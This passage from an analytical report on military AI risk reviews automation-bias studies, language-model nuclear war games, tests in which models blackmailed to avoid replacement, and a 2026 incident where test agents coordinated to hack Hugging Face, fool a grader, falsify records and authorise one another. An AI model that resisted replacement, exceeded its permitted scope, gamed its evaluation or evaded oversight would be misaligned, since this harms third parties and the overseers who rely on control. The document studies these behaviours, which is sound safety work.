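*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments. Roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten real rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to judge an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave its opinion, and the person could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described it as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Its advice was correct or incorrect at random.

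People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, but those rounds include ones in which the adviser agreed with them. On a question with two possible answers, an adviser who is right at random half the time will disagree with a person in about half the rounds. If people rarely switched after the adviser agreed, they switched in roughly 46% of the rounds in which the adviser disagreed.

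Respondents trusted a well-tested human analyst slightly more than a well-tested algorithm, but preferred the algorithm when both were still in testing. With other factors held constant, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched in about 20% of the rounds with AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Giving all soldiers a short introduction to AI might therefore make some wary ones too trusting, but the study compared different people and did not train anyone, so it can't show that a course would have this effect.

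It is also unclear how much of the switching was a mistake. On average, people got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given them 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart loses little by deferring to an adviser. Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public, arguing that fairly junior personnel do this kind of job and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently. The choice of sample seems the weakest part of the design, because a trained operator should do much better than 2.65 out of five. In their data, people with a perfect practice score switched in 18% of the AI rounds, compared with over 25% for people who got every practice round wrong. Trained crews would probably defer less often than the public did, at least in cases their training covers.

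Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the adviser worthless on purpose. Each of their 12 trials simulated a drone strike:

1. Eight grey images of places flashed past for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians.
2. One image came back without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which one it had carried.
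3. A robot agreed or disagreed with the participant at random.
4. The participant confirmed or changed the answer, then decided whether to fire a missile.

The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot introduced itself as fallible. Participants did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 135, from a university | 423, online |
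| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The last figure is below 50% because, if a person is right 65% of the time, a random objection to their answer is wrong 65% of the time. Someone who always gave way would be right in only 35% of these cases, and the online participants did not do much better.

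Participants also became about 16 percentage points more confident when the robot agreed with them and they kept their answer, even though its agreement was uninformative. An officer in this position in a real headquarters would sign the approval and sincerely report having been sure.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projected one, and a plain machine that showed its assessment in a text box still caused people to reverse 65.1% of their answers. A ranked list on a screen, like the ones Maven produces, might therefore have a similar influence. Participants did retain some reluctance to kill, as they were less willing to change their minds when they had first identified the target as civilian.

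In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, so deferring to it was reasonable given what they believed. But they had no basis for that belief, since nobody told them how often the robot was right and they never learned the outcome of any trial. Approvers in this position need measured error rates and another source of information more than they need a warning to be sceptical.

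Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. Such measures reduced overreliance on AI in an earlier experiment about planning healthy meals. They may help, but participants in both of these experiments committed to an answer before they heard the adviser, and many still deferred to it. An officer working through a list of recommended targets sees the recommendation first, so the experiments may underestimate the problem.

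The authors also say their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. Neither study tested soldiers, and both papers call for research on people who do this kind of work. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study from November 2025, is closer in subject because its participants faced ethical decisions in military scenarios with advice from a robot or a human. Many questioned whether a program could understand right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by the robot described following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as saving more lives.

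In these comments, people describe what they thought they were doing, which is weaker evidence than a count of what they did. Both findings could still be true, because people may reject a machine's moral advice while trusting it to identify what is in a picture. But the moral decision often depends on what is in the picture. An officer who would refuse any order to bomb a school may approve the strike if the software mislabels the school as a depot.

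These results weaken the case for the human-operator model's most popular remedy, and they also matter for the AI-agency model. An AI adviser with its own goal would not need control of a weapon if the people approving its recommendations deferred to it in at least half of their disagreements. But the experiments did not include such an adviser, which would presumably choose when to pursue its goal and give convincing reasons for its advice.

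### Language models in command of imaginary states

Some researchers remove the human approver by running war games played entirely by language models. Two papers from 2024 started this line of work. Rivera and co-authors had models run fictional nations. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases their arms races ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and co-authors compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes their finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario". Later summaries sometimes overstate this finding by saying that models are significantly more aggressive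 than experts. All the models in both papers are now several generations old.

The most detailed recent study is by Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. A turn went like this:

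1. Each model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced an intended action and privately chose a real one, which could be different.
4. The program revealed both actions at once and, with some exceptions, moved territory toward the side that had escalated further.
5. If an action was at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15% chance that an accident would raise it by one to three steps.

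The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. They saw a description of each option but not its score.

According to Payne, 95% of the games, or 20 of the 21, involved the use of tactical nuclear weapons. That figure counts every action scored at or above a limited nuclear strike, including accidental ones and two options that only threaten to destroy cities. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action and an accident escalated it. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Even so, the models used nuclear weapons far more readily than any government has since 1945. None of them chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Their mildest action was returning their forces to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of their choices.

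This behaviour could come from a goal of the model's own, from poor judgement, or from the instructions and rules of the game. The rules probably explain most of it. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. The briefings also encouraged escalation. In the first-strike scenario, the leader learned that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction" and that the enemy might launch within hours. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in that scenario, and a human player who believed the briefing might have done the same.

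GPT-5.2's behavior varied greatly with the scenario. In games without a deadline, it lost all four of its matches against other models, and its median peak escalation was the forward deployment of tactical nuclear weapons. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak was above the threat to destroy cities. Payne attributes the change mainly to time pressure but acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadlines from the rest of the scenarios. Two of the four deadline scenarios also told the leader that defeat meant national or political destruction. The race for mineral deposits is a cleaner test because it had a deadline but no such threat. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its matches there, although the rules gave the whole prize to whichever side held more territory when time ran out.

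The models also showed some poor judgement. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underweighing the risks of escalation, then threatened the enemy's cities in the same turn. Models kept making nuclear threats and strikes even though opponents backed down after only 25% of them. Whether this was poor judgement depends on the aim, though. It would be reckless for a real president, but escalating was often a good strategy for winning the game. Claude won all six of its open-ended matches against other models by escalating further than they did.

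Deception is not strong evidence that the model had a goal of its own either. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but 60 to 70% of its more serious actions went beyond what it had announced. The game required a public signal and a private action, which invited bluffing, and deceiving an enemy on behalf of one's own state is ordinary statecraft. A model deceiving the government it was supposed to serve would be stronger evidence, but the game included no such government.

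The best candidate for a goal that came from training is GPT-5.2's restraint. In open-ended games, it kept avoiding escalation while it lost territory. In one game, it stated its objective as reversing its losses "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment". Payne suspects that this restraint comes from training in which human raters rewarded harmless answers, although he cannot establish that from outside OpenAI. If he is right, the model had a preference for peace that did not come from the imaginary country it represented. Most people would welcome this preference in an adviser, but a defence ministry would call it misalignment if it relied on the adviser to make its threats credible.

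Jensen and colleagues put models under much less pressure. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's 23% were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

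Part of the gap between this figure and 95% comes from counting single answers in one study and games in the other. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision independently had a 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, 45% of games would include at least one such decision. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's briefings and scoring, his broader definition of use, and each model having to respond to a hostile opponent.

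The repeated questions give better evidence about whether models have goals. All five answers to an identical question agreed in only 43% of the crisis cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* tested prompts in Japanese, and some models recommended a strike far less often than they did in English. If a model had a settled preference for war, translating the prompt should not remove it.

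Models differ consistently from one another. In the crisis scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different patterns of answers. Training therefore leaves each model with tendencies, which a government would want to know about before choosing a supplier. But picking one option slightly more often is much less than having a goal.

Other studies have found more moderate behaviour. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four simulations of real-world crises. The models' choices were close to the human ones at first but diverged in later rounds, and their explanations stressed stability, coordination and reducing risk. Such explanations offer limited reassurance, because GPT-5.2 described a plan for several nuclear strikes in Payne's tournament as "controlled" and "strictly limited".

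*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple measures requiring little expertise showed promise in controlling escalation in a 14-day war game. The study used one small model without safety training, which the researchers expected to escalate more than most. It did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so it can't distinguish a prudent leader from one who gives in, a difference that matters in light of GPT-5.2's four defeats.

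The war games provide good evidence that language models give unstable advice that depends heavily on wording, but very little evidence that the models have war as a goal. A commander who delegated a crisis to one of these models would be taking a serious risk. That risk fits the human-operator threat model, in which a person trusts a tool in conditions where no one has tested it.

### Tests of misaligned behaviour

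Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested how models act when their goals conflict with the people they work for, whereas in the war games the model and its country were on the same side. The company gave 16 models from several developers access to email at fictional firms and assigned them harmless business goals. The models then received information that the firm planned to replace them, or that its new direction conflicted with their assigned goal. In the best-known scenario, the emails also revealed that the executive who planned the replacement was having an affair.

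*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages from Anthropic's account. They report that models from every major developer tested were sometimes willing to do what a disloyal employee might do, including blackmail and corporate espionage. In extreme scenarios, some took actions that could have led to a person's death. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, resorted to blackmail in 96% of the runs in one version of the affair scenario. When it published the results, Anthropic did not know of any such case in real use. (AI agents reached real systems without permission in 2026, but those incidents raise separate questions.)

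This experiment tests the AI-agency threat model more directly than any war game, because the AI models acted against the people in charge. Some did so when their only apparent reason was to avoid being replaced, as the power-seeking argument predicts for almost any broad goal. The experiment also covers the borderline case in Colonel Hamilton's drone story, in which a system treats the people who assigned its goal as obstacles.

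The scenarios were highly artificial, though. Anthropic's researchers placed the compromising secret where the model would find it and left few other ways to prevent the replacement. The setup resembled the plot of a thriller, and language models learn from a lot of fiction, so some of them may have continued the story in the most obvious way without any lasting wish to survive. The executive in the emails would be harmed either way, but the distinction matters a great deal for predicting whether the same model would plot against its operators during routine work such as scheduling fuel deliveries.

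In its post, Anthropic attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than "confusion or error". The evidence includes the reasoning that models wrote before they acted, which for some models included statements that blackmail was wrong. This text is useful, but it may not fully explain what caused the action. The word "deliberate" also suggests settled intentions like a person's, which the experiment did not establish.

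The rates are also hard to interpret because the model may behave differently when it suspects a test. In one variation, Claude Opus 4 considered whether its situation was real before it acted. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it judged real and in 6.5% of those it judged to be a test. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that the model behaved better because it thought it was being tested. But deceptive alignment would produce this pattern, and the result means that a low rate of bad behaviour in a test is weak evidence of safety if the model recognises the test.

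More recent tests use realistic technical work instead of office conflicts. On 28 September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unprompted supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) against targets outside its assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. The attacks were simulated, and the testers had switched off OpenAI's separate filters for dangerous cyber activity.

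Astra's rate is more than four times as high, but the figures count only completed attacks and Astra is much better at hacking, so it may not be four times as willing to exceed its instructions. If both models tried to attack in 40% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, the results would almost exactly match those the institute reported. To separate willingness from ability, researchers need to count attempts as well as successes.

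OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the software-security company Socket, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results could be correct. A model might respect an explicit boundary around one target and still look for a way around restrictions when a different kind of task becomes difficult. If so, a score for staying in bounds applies only to the kinds of tasks tested, and a buyer should not treat it as a general measure of obedience. Socket also points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less flattering outside findings, which appeared in the longer technical document published with the model.

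The institute's explanation of Astra's behaviour is fairly mundane. According to IT Brief UK, it said that the agent persistently pursued its assigned objective and explored other routes to it. On this account, people gave Astra its broad goal, and Astra chose an intermediate step that they would have forbidden. The imaginary staff agent that puts today's date on old intelligence records takes a similar shortcut, but Astra's involved attacking someone else.

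That is good evidence for one requirement of the AI-agency model, that a system will look for another way when its usual one is blocked, but not for the others. The institute's published explanation does not suggest that Astra kept a goal from one task to the next or tried to gain power for later use. Anthropic's experiment comes closer, since the models resisted replacement, but each run was a single short fictional scenario. Neither result demonstrates the long-running, hidden campaign that worries people most. Testing for one would require following the same system across many tasks, and a system capable of such a campaign might be good at passing the test.

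### From the laboratory to a headquarters

A laboratory experiment can refute a general claim with a modest sample, even if its conditions do not resemble war. In one experiment, a few hundred people reversed most of their answers after receiving random advice from a robot, which is enough to show that a human signature alone does not guarantee control over a strike. Similarly, Anthropic needed only a few scenarios to show that assigning an AI model harmless goals does not guarantee loyal behaviour.

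The rates measured in these experiments may not hold in a real headquarters, because they depend on conditions that differ there. Holbrook's robot was wrong half the time. A targeting system that armies buy should be wrong less often, so its users would see long runs of good advice and might stop checking. That would make them worse than the participants at catching errors. But officers also have training, colleagues, other intelligence and the prospect of a court martial, all of which should make them better. The published experiments don't show which of these effects is larger.

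The war games also give the model a different job from the one it has in current plans. Jensen and colleagues justify their multiple-choice format partly by noting that military planners prepare several courses of action for a decision-maker to compare. In their test, people wrote the options and the model chose one. In the Pentagon's Agent Network, the agents are meant to write the options and people to choose, and a multiple-choice test can't measure which options the agents would leave out. A better experiment would give one group of officers options written by a human staff and another group options written by a model, then compare their decisions. Exercises played by officials could include such a comparison, although nobody can repeat them thousands of times.

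Military versions of a model may also behave differently from the ones that researchers test, because an army could train a model further on its own data or ask for one that refuses fewer requests. The AI Security Institute tested Astra without OpenAI's cyber filters, which would block much of what a military cyber unit wants to do. The result is therefore less relevant to an ordinary customer but perhaps more relevant to such a unit. Any later change to a model could also alter its behaviour. The three models Payne tested have all since had successors, and his results may not apply to the newer models.

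Armies could collect much better evidence about their own approvers. Airport security services already insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays their staff examine, to see how many the staff catch. A headquarters could likewise insert false targets into its approval queue, with a technical block to prevent any attack on them. Each false target would resemble a known type of error, such as a school listed under an old military record. After a few months, the army would know how many of these errors its officers caught, how long they spent on each one, and whether they did worse when the queue was long.

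The same method would work less well on an AI agent that might have goals of its own. Testers could plant opportunities for the agent to exceed its permissions during routine work, where it would find a test harder to recognise. But they would have to think of those opportunities first, and testers found Astra using routes that its operators had not planned for.

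## Incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted beyond their instructions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

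### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out any other method. The test mistakenly included many exercises, perhaps 30 to 40% of the total, that nobody could solve this way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the exercises, and 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

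OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and let some run for days. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, so it left out several safeguards that the customer versions have.

The research organisation METR investigated with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The sequence below draws on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and on OpenAI's own account:

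- 8 July: An agent with an impossible exercise left a request for help in a software store that all the agents used. Others replied, and the store became a message board.
- 9 July: The agents could now calculate the flag for any exercise. However, they had read the test's published description and expected a grader to check how they had obtained it, so they began looking for ways to deceive the grader.
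- 10 July: An agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online.
- 11 July: Agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join in.
- 12 July: At about 01:30 UTC many agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why but suspects that some outside process ended their runs.
- 13 July: Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Over the next six days, agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems.
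- 20 July: OpenAI, following up a security alert from the day before, connected its agents to the attack.

The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. The agents also took over a program belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used someone's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, to store stolen credentials.

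None of this improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its flag, so the agents could have passed days earlier if they had submitted the flags they had calculated.

### A chain of command without people

The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. They divided up the work, set up mailboxes and began signing messages to prevent impersonation. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others. In one case, a coordinator told an agent to go ahead with a risky experiment if it would accept "permadeath", and it did.

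The agents also developed signals similar to military orders, using the words HOLD, VETO and GO. OpenAI describes an agent that held off running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first one wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" METR found a similar weakness in the veto system. An agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

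This should concern armed forces that plan to have AI agents pass tasks to one another. An agent may have learned that it needs permission without learning who can give it. If it accepts permission from any other agent, its action will be recorded as authorised even though no officer authorised it. Signed messages would not be enough to solve the problem, because a signature shows which agent sent an order but not whether that agent had the authority to send it.

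However, the agents overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause and accidentally impersonated each other. Salib and Goldstein's idea that coordinated copies amount to one decision-maker therefore only partly fits this case, even though nearly all the attackers were copies of one model.

### What the agents were after

METR inferred the agents' motives from the reasoning they wrote before acting, so "wanted" here is shorthand for a pattern in that text. METR used AI to sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the hour when joining peaked, and an agent could have several reasons.

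| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was understanding the grader for about 60 of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. In either case, they were trying to pass a test by cheating. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident, but it also says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of the supposed grader when they had held the correct flag for days. METR's emphasis on the grader seems more convincing for those agents, since many were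 already confident that their exercise had no solution to steal.

The agents recognized that Hugging Face was not part of the test. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few refused to take part. Others rejected only particular actions. For example, one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

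The investigation had serious limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack, to analyse it. METR noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. METR agreed the questions with OpenAI, which set the dates under review and could remove non-public information from the report. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had limited the review to 7–13 July, although METR gives the formal starting date as 26 June. The review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which a defence ministry would particularly want to know.

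METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators had influenced some of its drafting decisions. It stands by its conclusions, which are probably reliable on what most agents did and less reliable on rare behaviour, especially deception that an AI analyst might miss or excuse.

### Missed warnings and the shutdown

OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. Agents in training had started leaving each other messages in May, and by the end of that month an internal team had seen both the messages and forbidden internet access. Responders traced a monitoring alarm on 27 June to agents taking the ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the software store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new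 message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) includes these events among the signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI had software that monitors agents' written reasoning but did not run it on this test. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

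Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the agents. Responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and blocked the test from running. In the transcripts that METR quotes, agents that lost access to Hugging Face reported this or decided to wait. But OpenAI took nine days after the break-in to find out that the agents needed stopping. It reported every model in the family shut down on 23 July, but found another version running on 29 July. OpenAI had not fully lost control, but because it didn't know it needed to step in, the result for Hugging Face was much the same as if it had.

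### Other incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. A misconfigured test allows a more innocent explanation than the Hugging Face attack does, because an agent wrongly given access to a real company may treat it as part of the exercise. That error would be closer to a drone mistaking a bus for a military truck than to an agent entering a system it had identified as off limits.

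The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its own cyber tests, though a single run could include several. METR cites the institute's incident report as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so the behaviour is probably not specific to OpenAI's training.

Agents doing routine work have also caused damage. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was assigned an ordinary bug in December 2025. The agent decided that the most efficient fix was to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. It had legitimate access and no reason to hide. This may be the more likely kind of accident for an army, because a staff agent with permission to change records can do harm without breaking into anything.

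### Two readings of the attack

The Hugging Face attack supports the AI-agency model. No person intended it, and the agents' instructions prohibited it. OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample showed a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials, as the power-seeking argument predicts for almost any goal. Hundreds of them also cooperated, a possibility that critics of the argument could previously dismiss as speculation.

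The attack also weakens one reason for doubting that AI systems could carry out a campaign lasting weeks, which is that a model's goals may last no longer than a task. These agents left notes, and others continued their work. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access at OpenAI. No agent needed a lasting goal, because each new one had a similar problem and could read its predecessors' notes.

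One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. A reader of the post suggested a simpler interpretation, that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and that communication, concealment and influence over the evaluator were useful for that. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, had a similar impression. He said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously (Fortune, 2026).

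On that interpretation, much of the responsibility lies with people, and a human-operator theorist would call what happened weak supervision of a badly designed tool. OpenAI gave very persistent agents impossible exercises, days to work on them and a shared store through which they could communicate. During training, it had also rewarded agents by accident for cheating and for probing the systems around them, and both became more common as training went on. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers' models use, the tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

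The agents also showed little sign of deceptive alignment. They falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts, but the reasoning METR saw was about fooling the automated grader. METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from humans, which should have been the higher priority for a system with a secret long-term plan.

The agents' lack of weapons matters less, since the artificial entity in Mitre's testimony had none either. The agents also made no threats or demands, unlike the party to a war that Goldstein describes. Hugging Face had no chance to bargain with them, and the attack was over by the time the company published its first account.

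The actor and the means in this incident fit the AI-agency model. The goal is mixed, because people told the agents to pass the test but did not tell them to cheat. The point of failure is also mixed, because it combined misalignment with poor supervision. The remedies that worked, such as revoking passwords and shutting down machines, are ones ordinarily used against a human intruder. The incident therefore falls on the border between the two models, but closer to AI agency than any known case involving a deployed weapon.

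The same combination could arise in a military unit. Suppose a command tells its agents to disable an enemy air-defence network through one approved weakness, but the enemy has already fixed it. Agents that rarely give up might then attack a civilian telephone company whose lines the network uses. A cyber command would want persistence and teamwork in its agents, and OpenAI had trained its research model for both. A safer agent would need to be able to report that an order is impossible, and its trainers would have to reward it for doing so.

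### Signs of an uncontrolled agent

Bollinger and colleagues published their paper on 23 June, less than three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. They interviewed 14 specialists and proposed 12 signs that an AI system is operating outside human control, most of which outsiders could look for without secret access. They stress that nobody had tested the signs on a confirmed incident. The break-in allows a first, informal test of six of them.

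| Sign | Feasibility and value, according to the paper | In the Hugging Face attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Far more effort or skill than the aim deserves | High, high | Present, but recognisable only to someone who knew the aim |
| Public transcripts of an AI misbehaving | High, high | Unavailable, since the test had no outside users |
| Traffic to the companies that run AI models | Medium, high | Probably not noticeable, since OpenAI was running its own models |
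| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium, high | Present; one agent labelled a malicious code change as temporary diagnostics |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copying to new machines | Low without regulatory access, high | Connections present, and partly visible to OpenAI from late May |
| Continuous work at an inhuman pace | Medium, low | Present; tens of thousands of actions over a weekend |

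Most of these signs can show that software is carrying out an attack. They are much less useful for showing that nobody is directing it, because a criminal or an intelligence service could use agents that work as fast and conceal their activity as well as undirected ones. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes the attack's novelty to the operator's speed and autonomy rather than to the techniques it used.

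Of the six signs, a mismatch between skill and aim is the most useful for judging whether a human directed an attack. A human team able to find unknown flaws and take over a company's servers would normally want money, secrets or sabotage, but these agents were trying to pass an exam. As an invented example, suppose that one in twenty attacks by AI agents has no human behind it. If an inhuman pace appears in 90% of those attacks and 60% of directed ones, observing it raises the probability that no human is in charge from 5% to only about 7%. If a clear mismatch appears in 50% of undirected attacks and 5% of directed ones, observing it raises the probability to about 34%. A sign that is nearly always present can therefore be less informative than a rarer one. Even with a clear mismatch, a directed attack is still more likely in this example, and a clever attacker could fake the mismatch by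 stealing something worthless.

In its first statement, on 16 July, Hugging Face correctly wrote that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end". eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company had not determined which model was involved or whether "the attackers" had used a hosted one. The outside evidence had allowed the company to recognise the agents, but it still assumed that people were behind them, which was reasonable at the time.

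OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the attack to OpenAI's agents by comparing private records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also seen the address of an OpenAI system while investigating. To show that no employee had ordered the attack, investigators also needed the agents' instructions and written reasoning, which only OpenAI had. OpenAI chose to share these, but a rival government under suspicion might not, and in a crisis the government that was attacked might have to respond before it saw any such evidence.

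### Government responses

Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in September that US Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the attack. At the end of that month, an official confirmed to Reuters that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so it was not purely a reaction to it. Both inquiries treat the incidents as a matter of company conduct, as the human-operator model would.

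## What crisis exercises and surveys add

More than a year before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, RAND asked 50 officials and analysts how the United States should respond to a far more destructive attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the exercise, Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. RAND designed the exercise for 10 to 16 players, and each run had 11 to 14.

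### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss who might have done it and advise the president.

The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate. The players then advise the president again.

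| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only the fourth group consisted entirely of current or former officials. Two-thirds of all the players were analysts, so the exercise is better evidence of how national-security analysts think than of what a president's advisers would do.

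### Why the response depended on the attacker

In the first turn, the players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role for China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
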